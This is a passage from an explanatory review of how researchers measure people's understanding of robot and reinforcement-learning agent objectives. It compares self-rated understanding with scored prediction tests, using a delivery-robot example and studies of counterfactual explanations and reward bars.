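# Self-Reported and Measured Understanding of Robot and Agent Objectives

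## Robot objectives and two ways to ask whether a user understands them

People who share a building, a road or a workbench with a robot form beliefs about its goal. Researchers can ask them to rate how well they understand the robot (self-reported understanding), or score their answers to questions about its behaviour or goal that have known right answers (measured understanding). The two sometimes rise together, but an explanation can also make people feel better informed without improving their predictions, and designers who collect only ratings cannot detect when this happens.

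Many of the robots and software agents in this research learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and adjusts what it does. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the aim as letting the agent receive as much reward as possible while it acts. The reward function assigns a number to each state or action and is the usual way to specify an agent's objective, meaning what the agent is trying to achieve. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose reward function includes a large reward for picking up dirt and a large penalty for falling down stairs. Reversing at the top of the stairs is part of its policy. The owner can see the vacuum reverse but has to guess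 the rewards and penalties behind that behavior.

### A delivery robot and a mistaken user

Take a robot that carries parcels along the corridors of an office. It loses 1 point for every step, and a further 3 points for every step it takes right beside a person. Reaching the door earns the same amount by any route, so only the losses affect the choice:

total = −1 × (steps) − 3 × (steps beside a person)

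The robot trades speed against distance from people. Suppose the direct corridor takes 10 steps, one of them beside a person. That route adds up to 13 penalty points, one for each step and three more for the step beside the person. The robot would instead take a 12-step detour past nobody, which adds up to 12 points. If the detour took 14 steps, it would add up to 14 points, and the robot would go straight past the person.

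Researchers call quantities such as steps and closeness *features* and the numbers in front of them *weights*. The 3 and the 1 come from an example in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024), where a delivery robot avoids mud instead of people. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses the same form for a simulated car that trades efficiency against distance from other cars. Doubling both weights leaves every route the same, because only their ratio affects behaviour here. A user therefore doesn't need to know the actual numbers, and Huang and colleagues ask only that users understand the trade-off qualitatively.

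The user believes that the robot optimizes only for speed. That belief is her mental model, the set of beliefs she holds about the robot's objective and how it will act. A mental model can leave out most of how a system works. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) point out in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that nobody needs to understand a refrigerator's thermodynamics to work its controls. But a mental model must let her work out how the robot would act if circumstances were different, and hers doesn't, because she expects the robot to take the direct corridor every time.

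This mistake is easy to make. Lee and colleagues assume in their model of human learners that people start out leaning towards the shortest path. A robot's appearance can also mislead. Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why robots should be technical* that imitating human behaviour may please users but make it harder for them to anticipate what a robot can do.

On most days the user will also be right. The robot takes the direct corridor when it is empty or when the only detour is long. Huang and colleagues describe a similar case, a car on an empty highway. The car keeps its lane at the speed limit whatever its trade-off between efficiency and distance, so a passenger cannot learn that trade-off by watching it. Only a short detour around a person would expose the user's error, and she might wait weeks to see one.

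### Five questions for the user

A researcher who wants to know what she understands could put any of these questions to her.

| Measure | Question | Is there a right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour prediction | Someone is standing in the corridor and a detour adds two steps. Which of these four routes will the robot take? | Yes, the detour |
| Goal identification | Which of these four objectives did the designers train the robot on? | Yes, speed traded against distance from people |
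| Self-reported understanding | How well do you understand what the robot is trying to do? | No |
| Explanation satisfaction | Was the explanation complete, detailed enough and useful to you? | No |
| Confidence | How sure are you of the route you just chose? | No, though a researcher can check it against the answer |

Huang and colleagues used behaviour prediction. They showed people four trajectories in a new traffic scene and asked which one best matched the car's driving style. They could not ask people for the weights. They also could not ask people to drive as the car would, since people do not easily drive like somebody else. Goal identification came into use later as a test of explanations. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), a study of explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), Towers, Du and colleagues trained a separate agent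 on each of four reward functions in the video game Ms. Pacman. They then showed users an explanation of one agent's decision and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. The right answer is the reward function used in training. This method has a small limitation, because if an agent has learned its task badly, a user could read its behaviour correctly and still pick the wrong goal.

The two tests can give different results for the same person. The user of the delivery robot predicts most trips correctly but would pick the wrong objective from the list. Conversely, *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) notes that someone may know every feature and weight but be unable to turn them into a plan. With the delivery robot, that person would have to count steps at every junction. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and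 colleagues, 2018) recommends more than one test for this reason, and cites much older work in which people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

Any multiple-choice score needs a comparison with chance level, the score expected from guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. But a user can beat chance with incomplete beliefs about the robot. If six of ten route questions show empty corridors and four show a short detour around a person, the user scores 60% without knowing that people affect the robot's route. A group that gets no help shows how often such beliefs happen to give the right answer. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend including such a group in any study. The choice of questions matters as much. Huang and colleagues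 took all six test scenes from situations where the car had to deal with another car.

The remaining three questions use rating scales, usually with five or seven points. Towers and colleagues' scale for understanding runs from "Did Not Understand At All" to "Completely Understood", and their scale for confidence runs from "Very Unconfident" to "Very Confident". Researchers can't mark a 4 out of 5 as wrong, and one person may answer 4 where another would answer 3. Gyevnar and Towers conclude that such ratings measure users' opinions but don't show whether an explanation works for a given problem. They still want researchers to collect both kinds of measure, partly because users' opinions affect whether people adopt a system.

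The three ratings cover different things. A user rates her grasp of the robot as a whole for self-reported understanding, the material she received for explanation satisfaction, and one or more of her answers for confidence. She might find a page about the robot's battery clear and complete but learn nothing from it about routes. She might also say that she understands the robot in general but be unsure of her answer about one awkward junction.

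Published questionnaires do not always separate users' feeling of understanding from their opinion of the explanation. Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, yet most items on their scale are about the explanation, such as whether it has enough detail, seems complete, and serves the user's goals. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used an eight-item version with five-point answers, which includes the item "Through the explanation, I know how the machine learner works." A high total could therefore come from a well-made explanation or from a feeling of understanding. To validate the scale, Hoffman and colleagues had 35 practitioners judge whether the items belonged and eight volunteers rate explanations written to be good or bad. Neither check tested what the raters had learned, so the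 validation does not establish whether a high total reflects knowledge.

Robot studies often ask more specific questions. Participants in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) predicted a robot's behaviour in new settings and separately rated, on a five-point scale, how informative its demonstrations had been. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) uses its own five-point question about whether the information was enough to judge the robot's performance. The timing of such questions also matters, because taking a test can change people's opinion of what they know. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes users who rated their own understanding lower after a test of their mental model.

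### Help and its four possible results

Designers can help the user understand a robot's objective in several ways. An explanation gives reasons for a decision, such as "I turned left because someone was standing in the corridor." A demonstration shows the robot carrying out a task from start to finish. A policy summary is a short selection of the robot's behaviour meant to show how it acts in general. Designers can also state the objective itself, including its weights, which Sanneman and Shah call perhaps the most direct and complete way of communicating it.

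Suppose the user gets some such help, and researchers then look at her ratings and her accuracy. Four results are possible.

- Both rise. She watches the robot go two steps out of its way around a colleague, then watches it pass someone closely because the detour would have added four. She can now work out that one step beside a person costs the robot somewhere between two and four ordinary steps. She predicts new routes correctly and says that she understands the robot better.
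- Only ratings rise. A message on the robot's screen reads "I chose the best route to your office." She finds it clear, it fits what she already believed, and she goes on predicting the direct corridor.
- Only accuracy rises. She watches the same two trips and starts to predict routes correctly, but the robot now strikes her as more complicated than she had thought, and her rating stays where it was or drops.
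- Neither rises. The designers show her a chart of sensor readings. She finds it useless, and she is right.

Studies usually report these results for groups, and a "rise" is relative to either the same people before the help or other people who got different help or none. Explanation satisfaction allows only some of these comparisons, because nobody can rate an explanation before receiving one. Flat accuracy may make the help look worse than it was if most of the questions involve empty corridors, because people then have little room to improve.

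Help that raises people's ratings of their own understanding without improving their predictions is not always faulty. If people already predicted the robot well, their higher ratings are more accurate. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) similarly argues that an explanation should raise trust and satisfaction only where the increase is justified. A rise in ratings is worrying when people's predictions were poor and stay poor.

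### Correcting, relying on or stopping a robot

In the corridor, the user cannot check whether she understands the robot correctly, so she acts on her own sense of how well she understands it.

A user who misunderstands a robot's objective can correct the wrong thing. If she sees the robot leave the direct corridor, takes this for a fault and teaches it to go straight, she removes the weight on distance from people that the designers wanted. Sanneman and Shah argue that a person teaches a robot its reward function faster and better if she can see the gaps in what it has learned. The survey *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) found that systems which report their learning back to the teacher can improve the teaching. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) used a real robot arm to compare two kinds of report, an explanation and a run of the robot's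 current behaviour, each shown to people before they gave corrective demonstrations. A teacher who feels that she already understands the robot's objective may see no reason to look at either.

The user faces the same difficulty when relying on the robot. Expecting it to take the fastest route, the user sends an urgent contract through a crowded lunchtime corridor, and the contract arrives late. Such errors are harder to catch when the robot is far away. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020) addresses wrong assumptions, misuse and over-trust among operators who typically see their robot as a moving dot on a screen.

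The user may think the robot is lost when it turns off the direct corridor, press the stop button, and leave it blocking a hallway. A colleague with the opposite mistaken belief, that the robot always keeps clear of people, could do more harm. He would let it keep going when the only detour is long, and it would pass within inches of someone on crutches.

Gyevnar and Towers warn that strong incorrect beliefs can leave users worse off than people who had no explanation. A user who is wrong and certain has no reason to check again before acting, as someone wrong but unsure might. A user who predicts the robot well but doubts herself will keep supervising it when she does not need to.

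## Comparing a rating with a test score

A study that collects both ratings and test scores can answer three questions that are easy to confuse but can have different answers. Did the help raise the average rating and the average score? Do users who rate their understanding higher also score higher? Is an individual user more confident in her right answers than in her wrong ones?

### Groups and individuals

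This example uses eight invented users of the delivery robot. Four get no help, and four read the message "I chose the best route to your office." All eight rate their understanding from 1 to 5 and answer ten route questions.

| No help: rating | No help: right answers | Message: rating | Message: right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

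The average rating is 3 without the message and 4 with it, but both groups average 5.5 right answers. The message made people feel better informed and taught them nothing. Yet within each group, the people with higher ratings mostly got more answers right. The usual measure of that relation is the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

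Here x is a user's rating, y is her score, x̄ and ȳ are the group's averages, and Σ means the sum over users. For the group without help, the numerator is 3 and the denominator is √(2 × 5), or 3.16, so r is 0.95. It is also 0.95 in the message group, because adding a point to every rating raises the average by a point too, so each rating stays the same distance from the average. A researcher who reported only r would conclude that ratings track knowledge very well and would miss the inflation.

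Conversely, help might raise both the average rating and the average test score even though, within each group, confident users score no better than doubtful ones. If a researcher pools the groups, r will be positive only because the helped users are higher on both measures. Pooling the eight users in the table instead lowers r, to 0.77. A researcher who wants to know about individuals should therefore calculate r within each group.

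On a rating scale, the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Many researchers therefore use Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which applies Pearson's correlation formula to people's ranks.

### One user's right and wrong answers

Researchers need a user's confidence in each answer, preferably as a probability, to find out whether she knows which answers to doubt. Suppose she is 90% confident in each of her answers to five questions about crowded corridors and gets three right. She is 50% confident in each of her answers to five questions about empty corridors with two routes of nearly equal length, and gets four right.

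overconfidence = mean stated probability − share of answers right = 70% − 70% = 0

She looks faultless because her errors run in opposite directions and cancel. Calibration error stops them from cancelling. The researcher sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap in each group without its sign, and weights it by the group's size:

calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |mean confidence in group − share right in group|

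For this user it is ½ × |90 − 60| + ½ × |50 − 80|, or 30 percentage points. Part of that is unavoidable with so few answers, because nobody can get exactly 90% of five questions right. Even an ideal user would be off by at least 10 points in the first group.

One common measure of discrimination pairs each right answer with each wrong one. A pair counts 1 if she was surer of the right answer, ½ if she was equally sure of both, and 0 if she was surer of the wrong one. The average, known as the area under the ROC curve, is 1 for someone who is always surer when right and 0.5 for someone whose confidence has no relation to accuracy. Her seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. She was surer of the right answer in 3, equally sure in 10 and surer of the wrong answer in 8, so her average is 8/21, or 0.38, which means she tends to be surer when she is wrong. A colleague who says 95%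 on five right answers and 85% on five wrong ones is overconfident by 40 points but discriminates perfectly.

This measure uses only the order of the answers, so it also works with a 5-point confidence scale. Overconfidence is harder to measure on that scale because a rating has no definite percentage equivalent. If a user rates her understanding 4 out of 5 and scores 60%, reading the 4 as 80% makes her overconfident by 20 points. But the scale starts at 1, which puts a 4 three quarters of the way up, so the gap could equally be 15 points. She gave neither percentage, and may have meant only that she gets the general idea. If the researcher replaced a few hard questions with easy ones set in empty corridors, her score would rise and the apparent overconfidence would disappear, even though her rating and her beliefs about the robot hadn't changed. Asking her how many of the ten questions she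 thinks she got right would put both numbers in the same unit.

### What a short test does to a correlation

Luck plays a large part in any ten-question test. Reliability is the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects lasting differences between them, with 1 meaning that luck plays no part. Low reliability in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of rating × reliability of test)

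If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.8 for the rating and 0.4 for the test, the observed correlation will average 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.4), or about 0.28. Readers could easily take this as evidence that people judge their own understanding poorly, when much of the weakness in the correlation comes from the test's low reliability. Doubling the test's length with similar questions would raise its reliability to about 0.57 and the expected correlation to about 0.34.

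A short test is less of a problem when comparing group averages. Lucky and unlucky guesses roughly cancel out across a group, so a short test makes the difference between two groups harder to detect but does not systematically shrink it.

The formula assumes that luck affects the rating and the test separately. If users see their scores before they rate their understanding, a few lucky guesses can raise both the score and the rating, and the observed correlation may be too high.

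### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Questionnaires usually have less trouble with reliability. The best-known one in this field, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, was built by Hoffman and colleagues only to measure the satisfaction of people who have worked with a system and received its explanations. They distinguish this satisfaction from an explanation's "goodness", which independent researchers can judge with a checklist and without any particular user in mind.

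The draft had nine statements, and Hoffman and colleagues dropped one about irrelevant details because many respondents found it confusing. They report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, which is high for so short a scale. Alpha estimates reliability from how closely the answers to different items agree, but close agreement doesn't establish what the items have in common. In the trial with eight volunteers, the "bad" explanations were sparse and contained both irrelevant details and some false statements. Their lower ratings therefore can't show whether users would mark down an explanation that was clear, detailed and false, which is the dangerous kind for somebody with a mistaken belief about a robot.

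Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that a satisfying explanation helps users form a good mental model, which in turn helps them trust the system appropriately and work well with it. They never treat satisfaction as proof of understanding, and they ask for separate measures of each stage. *Beyond Satisfaction* similarly lists satisfaction, comprehension and team performance as three levels of evaluation. It also relays the argument that evaluation should not stop at comprehension, because neither ratings nor tests of mental models predict well how much an explanation helps a human-agent team.

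Agreement between ratings is limited evidence of understanding. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations in 30 scenarios for satisfaction, completeness, trust, fairness and several other qualities. Scenarios rated highly on one quality were mostly rated highly on the others. A general liking for an explanation could produce this pattern whether or not people learned anything from it.

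### A questionnaire set against task scores

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, collected ratings and scores from the same 286 people, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants read short scenarios about imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions that called for common sense. A virtual agent, pictured as a small humanoid robot, suggested answers and was wrong on five of the fourteen main questions. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of seven kinds of explanation or to none. They wrote the explanations themselves, so that a wrong suggestion came with a matching wrong explanation.

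At the end, participants completed a 30-item questionnaire with seven-point answers. The items covered whether the explanations were clear and useful, and whether participants could, for example, repeat the agent's steps. Total scores can range from 30 to 210.

The kind of explanation people saw changed their average rating. People given counterfactual explanations, which described how the scenario would have to change for the agent to pick its second choice, gave an average rating of 177. The average was 158 for people given no explanation and 145 for those given a table of probabilities for each answer. Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the eight groups.

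Among individual participants, those with higher questionnaire totals tended to answer more questions correctly, but the correlation was weak (ρ = 0.15). With 286 participants, a plausible range is roughly 0.03 to 0.26. Questionnaire totals correlated much more strongly with a separate survey of trust in the agent (0.56).

Unreliable measurement could account for some of the weakness in the correlation. Silva and colleagues report alphas of 0.81 to 0.83 for the three parts of a shortened questionnaire. If the full questionnaire had a reliability of 0.8 and the fourteen questions had 0.4, a true correlation of about 0.27, which is still modest, would produce the observed 0.15.

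Other features of the study could have raised the correlation. Participants saw the correct answer and their running score after every question and completed the questionnaire only at the end, so those who had seen their score climb had a reason to think well of the explanations. Careful readers may also have both understood the explanations better and answered more questions correctly. Silva and colleagues suggest that trust may partly explain the correlation, since people who trust an agent that is usually right should score above average. But they also found that people with higher questionnaire totals did not accept more of the agent's suggestions, which makes this explanation doubtful.

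In their discussion, Silva and colleagues go further and say that explainability significantly improves performance. The random assignment doesn't support this, because people who got explanations were not detectably more accurate than people who got none. The correlation alone can't support it either, and Silva and colleagues say early in the paper that they did not investigate cause and effect.

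The accuracy score in this study also does not measure understanding of an agent. Participants had to work out what an imaginary person would prefer or do, and could often answer without the agent's help. The instructions also told them that a different agent was advising them on every question, so they had no single agent to learn about. The study provides evidence on whether people who like explanations do better at a task, but only indirect evidence on whether they can predict what a robot will do.

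A randomized study published in 2024 gave the same seven kinds of explanation, or none, to 81 members of two neurology societies and 284 people from the general population. As in the earlier work, people's ratings of explainability predicted performance, but the kind of explanation did not. This time, greater neurology experience combined with higher ratings was associated with worse performance (p = 0.02). Because that result involves experience as well as ratings, it doesn't establish a negative correlation among people in general, but it suggests that the small positive correlation among online workers may not hold for specialists.

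### What ratings and tests can each establish

Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to choose measures according to what an explanation is for. They call an explanation actionable if it can affect what people do, and argue that only observed behaviour can establish this. They add that ratings may vary with how a question is worded and who answers it, and that researchers often adopt Hoffman and colleagues' recommendations without much grounding in survey design.

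They also acknowledge that tests have limits. Predictions of an agent's next action are easy to score, but the action may be easy to guess, and one correct prediction reveals little about an agent that takes hundreds of actions to reach its goal. Asking for the overall goal, as Towers and colleagues did with Ms. Pacman, requires researchers to train a separate agent for each of several reward functions. Both tests also restrict the explanations that researchers can study. For example, if the delivery robot announces "I am about to turn left", a user can say which way it will turn just by repeating the announcement.

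Another option is to ask users what would have to change for the agent to act differently. The user of the delivery robot might have to choose between two possible changes, moving the person out of the corridor or charging the robot's battery. An explanation that already lists such changes would also reveal the answer to this question.

Ratings are well suited to questions about the user's experience. Designers who want to know which of two displays people prefer, how tiring each one is, or whether people would use either one again should ask them, because a test score doesn't measure these things. Researchers who collect both ratings and test scores can also check, as Gyevnar and Towers suggest, whether people who feel sure are more accurate.

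An evaluation of PolicyExplainer, an interface for questioning a trained agent, shows what ratings can support and what they leave open. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes the interface, which is designed for people without expertise in reinforcement learning. Users can ask why the agent takes an action, why it doesn't take another, or when it takes a particular action. The system answers using a decision tree, a branching series of checks on the situation, which the researchers fitted to the agent's policy. To explain why the agent rejected an action, the system finds the most similar situation in which the agent would take it and shows the conditions for both choices.

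Ten computer science graduate students compared PolicyExplainer's visual answers with written explanations from an older method. They completed nine trials with each interface, in which the agent was a simulated taxi that had to collect a passenger, and told the administrator when they thought they understood the agent's decision. Then they rated the explanations on a seven-point scale. PolicyExplainer's lowest rating for ease of understanding was higher than the written version's highest, and all ten students preferred PolicyExplainer.

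The times were less clear. "Why" questions took 40 seconds on average with the visual display and 98 with the text, but "when" questions took 56 seconds with either. Some students gave up on the text, which distorts the text averages. Gyevnar and Towers call completion time easy to measure but very noisy, and propose recording it alongside a scored test. In this study, timing stopped when a student felt she understood, so a quick misunderstanding would have counted as a good result.

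The study gives good evidence that these students found the visual answers took less effort than the written ones. One student said of the written explanations, "I felt like giving up." Mishra and colleagues also conclude that PolicyExplainer promotes understanding better than text, but they report no scored questions about what the agent would do. The decision trees matched the agents' policies at least 99% of the time, so the explanations were accurate, but this does not show what the students understood from them.

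In a later part of the session, all ten students explored a robot that could carry two boxes but had learned to pick up only one at a time. They said the explanations helped them make sense of this. Mishra and colleagues had the robot's complete policy, so they could have tested this understanding by showing each student a new scene, with the robot holding one box and standing beside another, and asking what the robot would do next.

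## Explanations of single decisions

Other researchers have gone further than Mishra and colleagues by explaining single decisions to people and then testing what those people learned. These studies all used games or simulations, and most date from 2019 to 2023, with one from 2025. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that one popular method, the counterfactual explanation, is still limited to simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

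### Ways to explain a detour

Suppose the delivery robot turns off the direct corridor, where a colleague is standing, and the user wants to know why. A counterfactual explanation often takes the form of a picture, called a counterfactual state. The user would see the same corridor without the colleague, and a label saying that the robot would then go straight. To make such a picture, a system starts from the current state s and an action a′ that the agent did not choose. It looks for a state s′ that differs from s as little as possible and satisfies

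π(s′) = a′

where π is the agent's policy. The change has to be small because a user may take anything that changes for a reason. If a potted plant also vanished from the picture, she might conclude that the robot avoids plants.

Reward decomposition shows the amounts behind a choice. Many agents choose by comparing Q-values. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes an action now and follows its policy afterwards. Normally this is a single number, which gives the user no reasons. Designers can instead train the agent to keep a separate estimate for each type of reward, c, and add them up:

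Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

For the 10-step corridor and the 12-step detour, leaving out the reward for arriving, the estimates would be:

| Route | Steps | Steps beside a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct corridor | −10 | −3 | −13 |
| Detour | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Users usually see these numbers as bars.

A designer can also explain a decision by describing what the agent experienced during training. The robot may have received hundreds of penalties near people, but a single Q-value does not show where they came from. Extra models trained alongside the agent can record this and provide an explanation such as "The direct corridor passes close to a person, and the detour does not."

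Each of these explains one decision, and the user has to infer how the robot would make others. The picture and the sentence both show that people affect the route, but neither helps her predict what the robot will do if the detour takes 14 steps. She can predict that from the bars if she does the arithmetic.

### Altered screens from Ms. Pacman

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) tested counterfactual pictures on three agents that played Ms. Pacman. The first agent received the game's usual rewards, which are largest for eating blue ghosts. The second received rewards only for power pills, which turn ghosts blue. The third received 1 point for every step it survived, so it concentrated on avoiding ghosts.

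To make the pictures, Huber and colleagues borrowed a technique that turns photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. They ran each agent, sorted the screens by the action it chose, and trained two neural networks to turn, say, a "go left" screen into a "go right" screen. The generator alters the screen. The discriminator judges whether a screen looks real and guesses which action the agent would choose in it. Training reduces the generator's loss:

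loss = L_adv + L_cls + 10 × L_rec

L_adv is high when the altered screen looks fake, and L_cls is high when the discriminator predicts an action other than the intended one. L_rec discourages needless changes. It is the difference between the original screen and the one the generator produces when it converts the altered screen back.

The generator therefore learns from a guess about the agent, and the guess is often wrong. When Huber and colleagues fed altered screens to the three agents, the agents took the intended action in only 46% to 59% of cases. With an older method from Olson and colleagues (2021), they did so in 20% to 28%. Many of the altered screens thus misrepresent the agent, and participants may well have seen some of them.

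The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. After exclusions, 30 people saw no counterfactuals, 28 saw the older kind and 23 saw the new kind. For each agent, everyone saw five screens and the action the agent chose on each. People in the two counterfactual groups could also move a slider under each screen to turn it into the altered one. All participants then selected, from a list of six, up to two objects that mattered most to the agent's strategy. They scored a point if they chose the right object and no other, except that they could also choose Pacman and still score.

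People who saw no counterfactual pictures averaged 0.8 out of 3 points, those who saw the older pictures averaged 1.18, and those who saw the new ones averaged 1.65. The group with the new pictures scored higher than both the group without pictures (p = 0.001) and the group with the older ones (p = 0.038). The group without pictures had learned very little, since someone who named one object other than Pacman at random would average 0.6.

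The exclusions slightly weaken the comparison. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people for each group and removed anyone who never looked at a counterfactual, but this rule could not apply to people who weren't given any. The group with the new pictures lost seven people and the group without pictures lost none, so the first group may have ended up with more diligent participants.

### A p value of 0.996

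Satisfaction ratings did not follow the scores. On a five-point scale adapted from Hoffman and colleagues, people without counterfactuals averaged 3.77 and people with the older pictures averaged 3.20 (p = 0.004). Huber and colleagues predicted that the new pictures would satisfy people more than no pictures, and tested only for that (p = 0.996).

The p-value from a one-tailed test like this one is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to the prediction as the one observed, so a value near 0 supports the prediction. A value of 0.996 means that chance alone would almost always produce such a result, so the ratings must have leaned strongly towards the group without pictures. A test for *lower* satisfaction would have given a p-value of about 0.004 (1 − 0.996), and a test for a difference in either direction about 0.008.

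This reading is an inference from the published p value. Huber and colleagues say only that the new pictures did not increase satisfaction and that the older ones satisfied people less than no explanation did. They did not plan the reversed test, so this reading calls for some caution. Still, the people who scored twice as high were probably less satisfied. They had the most favourable attitude to AI of the three groups, so a general dislike of AI does not explain this.

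The same reasoning applies to the older pictures' effect on understanding. Huber and colleagues expected those pictures to mislead people, so they tested whether the group without pictures scored higher, which gave p = 0.953. Testing in the opposite direction would give about 0.047, and a two-sided test about 0.09. The older pictures probably helped a little, but the evidence is much weaker here.

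Huber and colleagues suggest that the pictures took effort to interpret, but the groups spent similar amounts of time on the tasks, which does not particularly support this. Some participants also complained of visual flaws in the pictures. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, 206 people rated counterfactual explanations that did not involve trained agents, and an explanation's complexity appeared unrelated to how satisfying they found it.

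Participants also chose which agent should play on their behalf, either to score points or to survive. Neither kind of picture helped them choose. The agent that avoided ghosts survived about 6,490 steps on average, compared with roughly 700 for each of the others, but it scored the fewest points. Huber and colleagues point out that people often expect a longer game to bring more points. A participant with that expectation could know exactly what the agent avoids and still choose it to score points.

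### Counterfactuals the agent can reach

If half the pictures are wrong, users' dissatisfaction may have little to do with counterfactuals themselves. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) offered a sounder kind of counterfactual. The system searches through sequences of actions from the current situation. It favours situations that the agent can reach in few steps, by actions it is likely to take, and where the agent will probably still take the alternative action even if chance events intervene. It then discards any situation in which the agent would not take that action.

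A test in a small grid world compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL. The agent has to line up with a dragon and shoot it. Trees and walls block the way, and the agent can chop them down but receives a penalty for doing so. GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals led to the intended action 58% of the time, while RACCER's did so 100% of the time. But RACCER found no counterfactual in about a quarter of cases, mostly because a well-trained agent would never take the requested action.

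Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people on Prolific and analysed 121 of them, 63 with RACCER and 58 with the other method. Participants studied ten situations for each of two agents, with two counterfactuals per situation, and then predicted the agent's action in ten new situations without help. The RACCER group got 76.19% right, against 70.94% in the other group (p = 0.0185), a difference of about one answer in twenty.

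They also rated the explanations as more useful (p = 0.0057), more complete (p = 0.0095) and more detailed (p = 0.0190). The groups did not differ significantly on how trustworthy, reliable or actionable they found the explanations. Every group saw counterfactuals, so the study cannot show whether people would have been happier without them, as they were in the Ms. Pacman study.

One agent took long, low-cost routes, and the other chopped through walls to finish quickly. Participants had to say which they would use to save costs and which to save time. The RACCER group chose correctly 53.17% of the time and the other group 58.62%, with no significant difference. Participants could predict about three moves in four, but they did little better than chance (50%) at identifying which agent kept costs low.

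### Reward bars

Reward bars show how much of each type of reward the agent expects to gain or lose, which brings users closer to the reward function. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested them on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack something in one of four map quadrants. Participants saw reward bars, saliency maps (images that highlight what most affects the agent's estimates), both or neither.

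Afterwards, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Researchers marked the descriptions against four basic concepts, such as the agent's aim of maximizing its score. People who saw both bars and saliency maps scored higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). People who saw bars, with or without saliency maps, also scored higher than those who did not (p = 0.012). The evidence for a similar effect from saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

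The bars also revealed a fault in the agent's estimates, which included large penalties for hitting friendly units, even for attacks on enemies. The penalties were left over from training, when the agent had sometimes attacked at random. They remained although the trained agent seemed never to attack a friendly unit unless it had no alternative. All eight participants who noticed the problem had seen the bars.

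The results for predictions were much less favourable. At each decision point, people chose a quadrant before they saw the explanation for that decision, so only earlier explanations could help them. No group became more accurate as the session went on. At four points, at least three quarters of the people without explanations were right. Where the agent's choice was counterintuitive, every group scored 25% or less, no better than guessing. At three points, the people with both explanations did worst and the people with neither did best. At one of these, a participant without explanations predicted correctly by assuming that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. Participants with both explanations tried to take everything into account, and they ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

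Anderson and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire but report no ratings from it. Their study is evidence only about accuracy, and the results depend on whether participants had to describe the agent or predict its behavior.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people could identify what agents prioritized in a driving simulation and in Ms. Pacman. One driving agent received 8 for being in the right-most lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. Participants were randomly assigned to see reward bars or not, and the situations they saw also varied. Those with bars identified the priorities better. Huber and colleagues report that people with bars reached 60% of the maximum score and that their satisfaction did not differig significantly from that of people without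 bars. In Huber and colleagues' own, similar test, people shown the new counterfactual pictures reached 50%.

The test favored people who saw the bars, however. In Ms. Pacman, an agent's priorities do not follow directly from its rewards. An agent with equal weights spends most of its effort on ordinary pills because the maze is full of them. Septon and colleagues therefore determined the correct answers by watching each agent's actions and Q-values over several full games. The bars display those same Q-values, so people who saw them had some of the information used to set the answers. This makes the test a fair measure of whether people can read the bars, but a weaker measure of whether they could predict the agent's behavior in a situation where no bars are shown.

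### Bars combined with alternative outcomes

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, used the driving simulation again and added a method called COViz. It forces the agent to take its second-best action once, lets it follow its policy for another seven steps, and shows a video of this alternative beside what the agent actually did. With the delivery robot, the user would see the robot take the detour alongside a video of it squeezing past her colleague instead.

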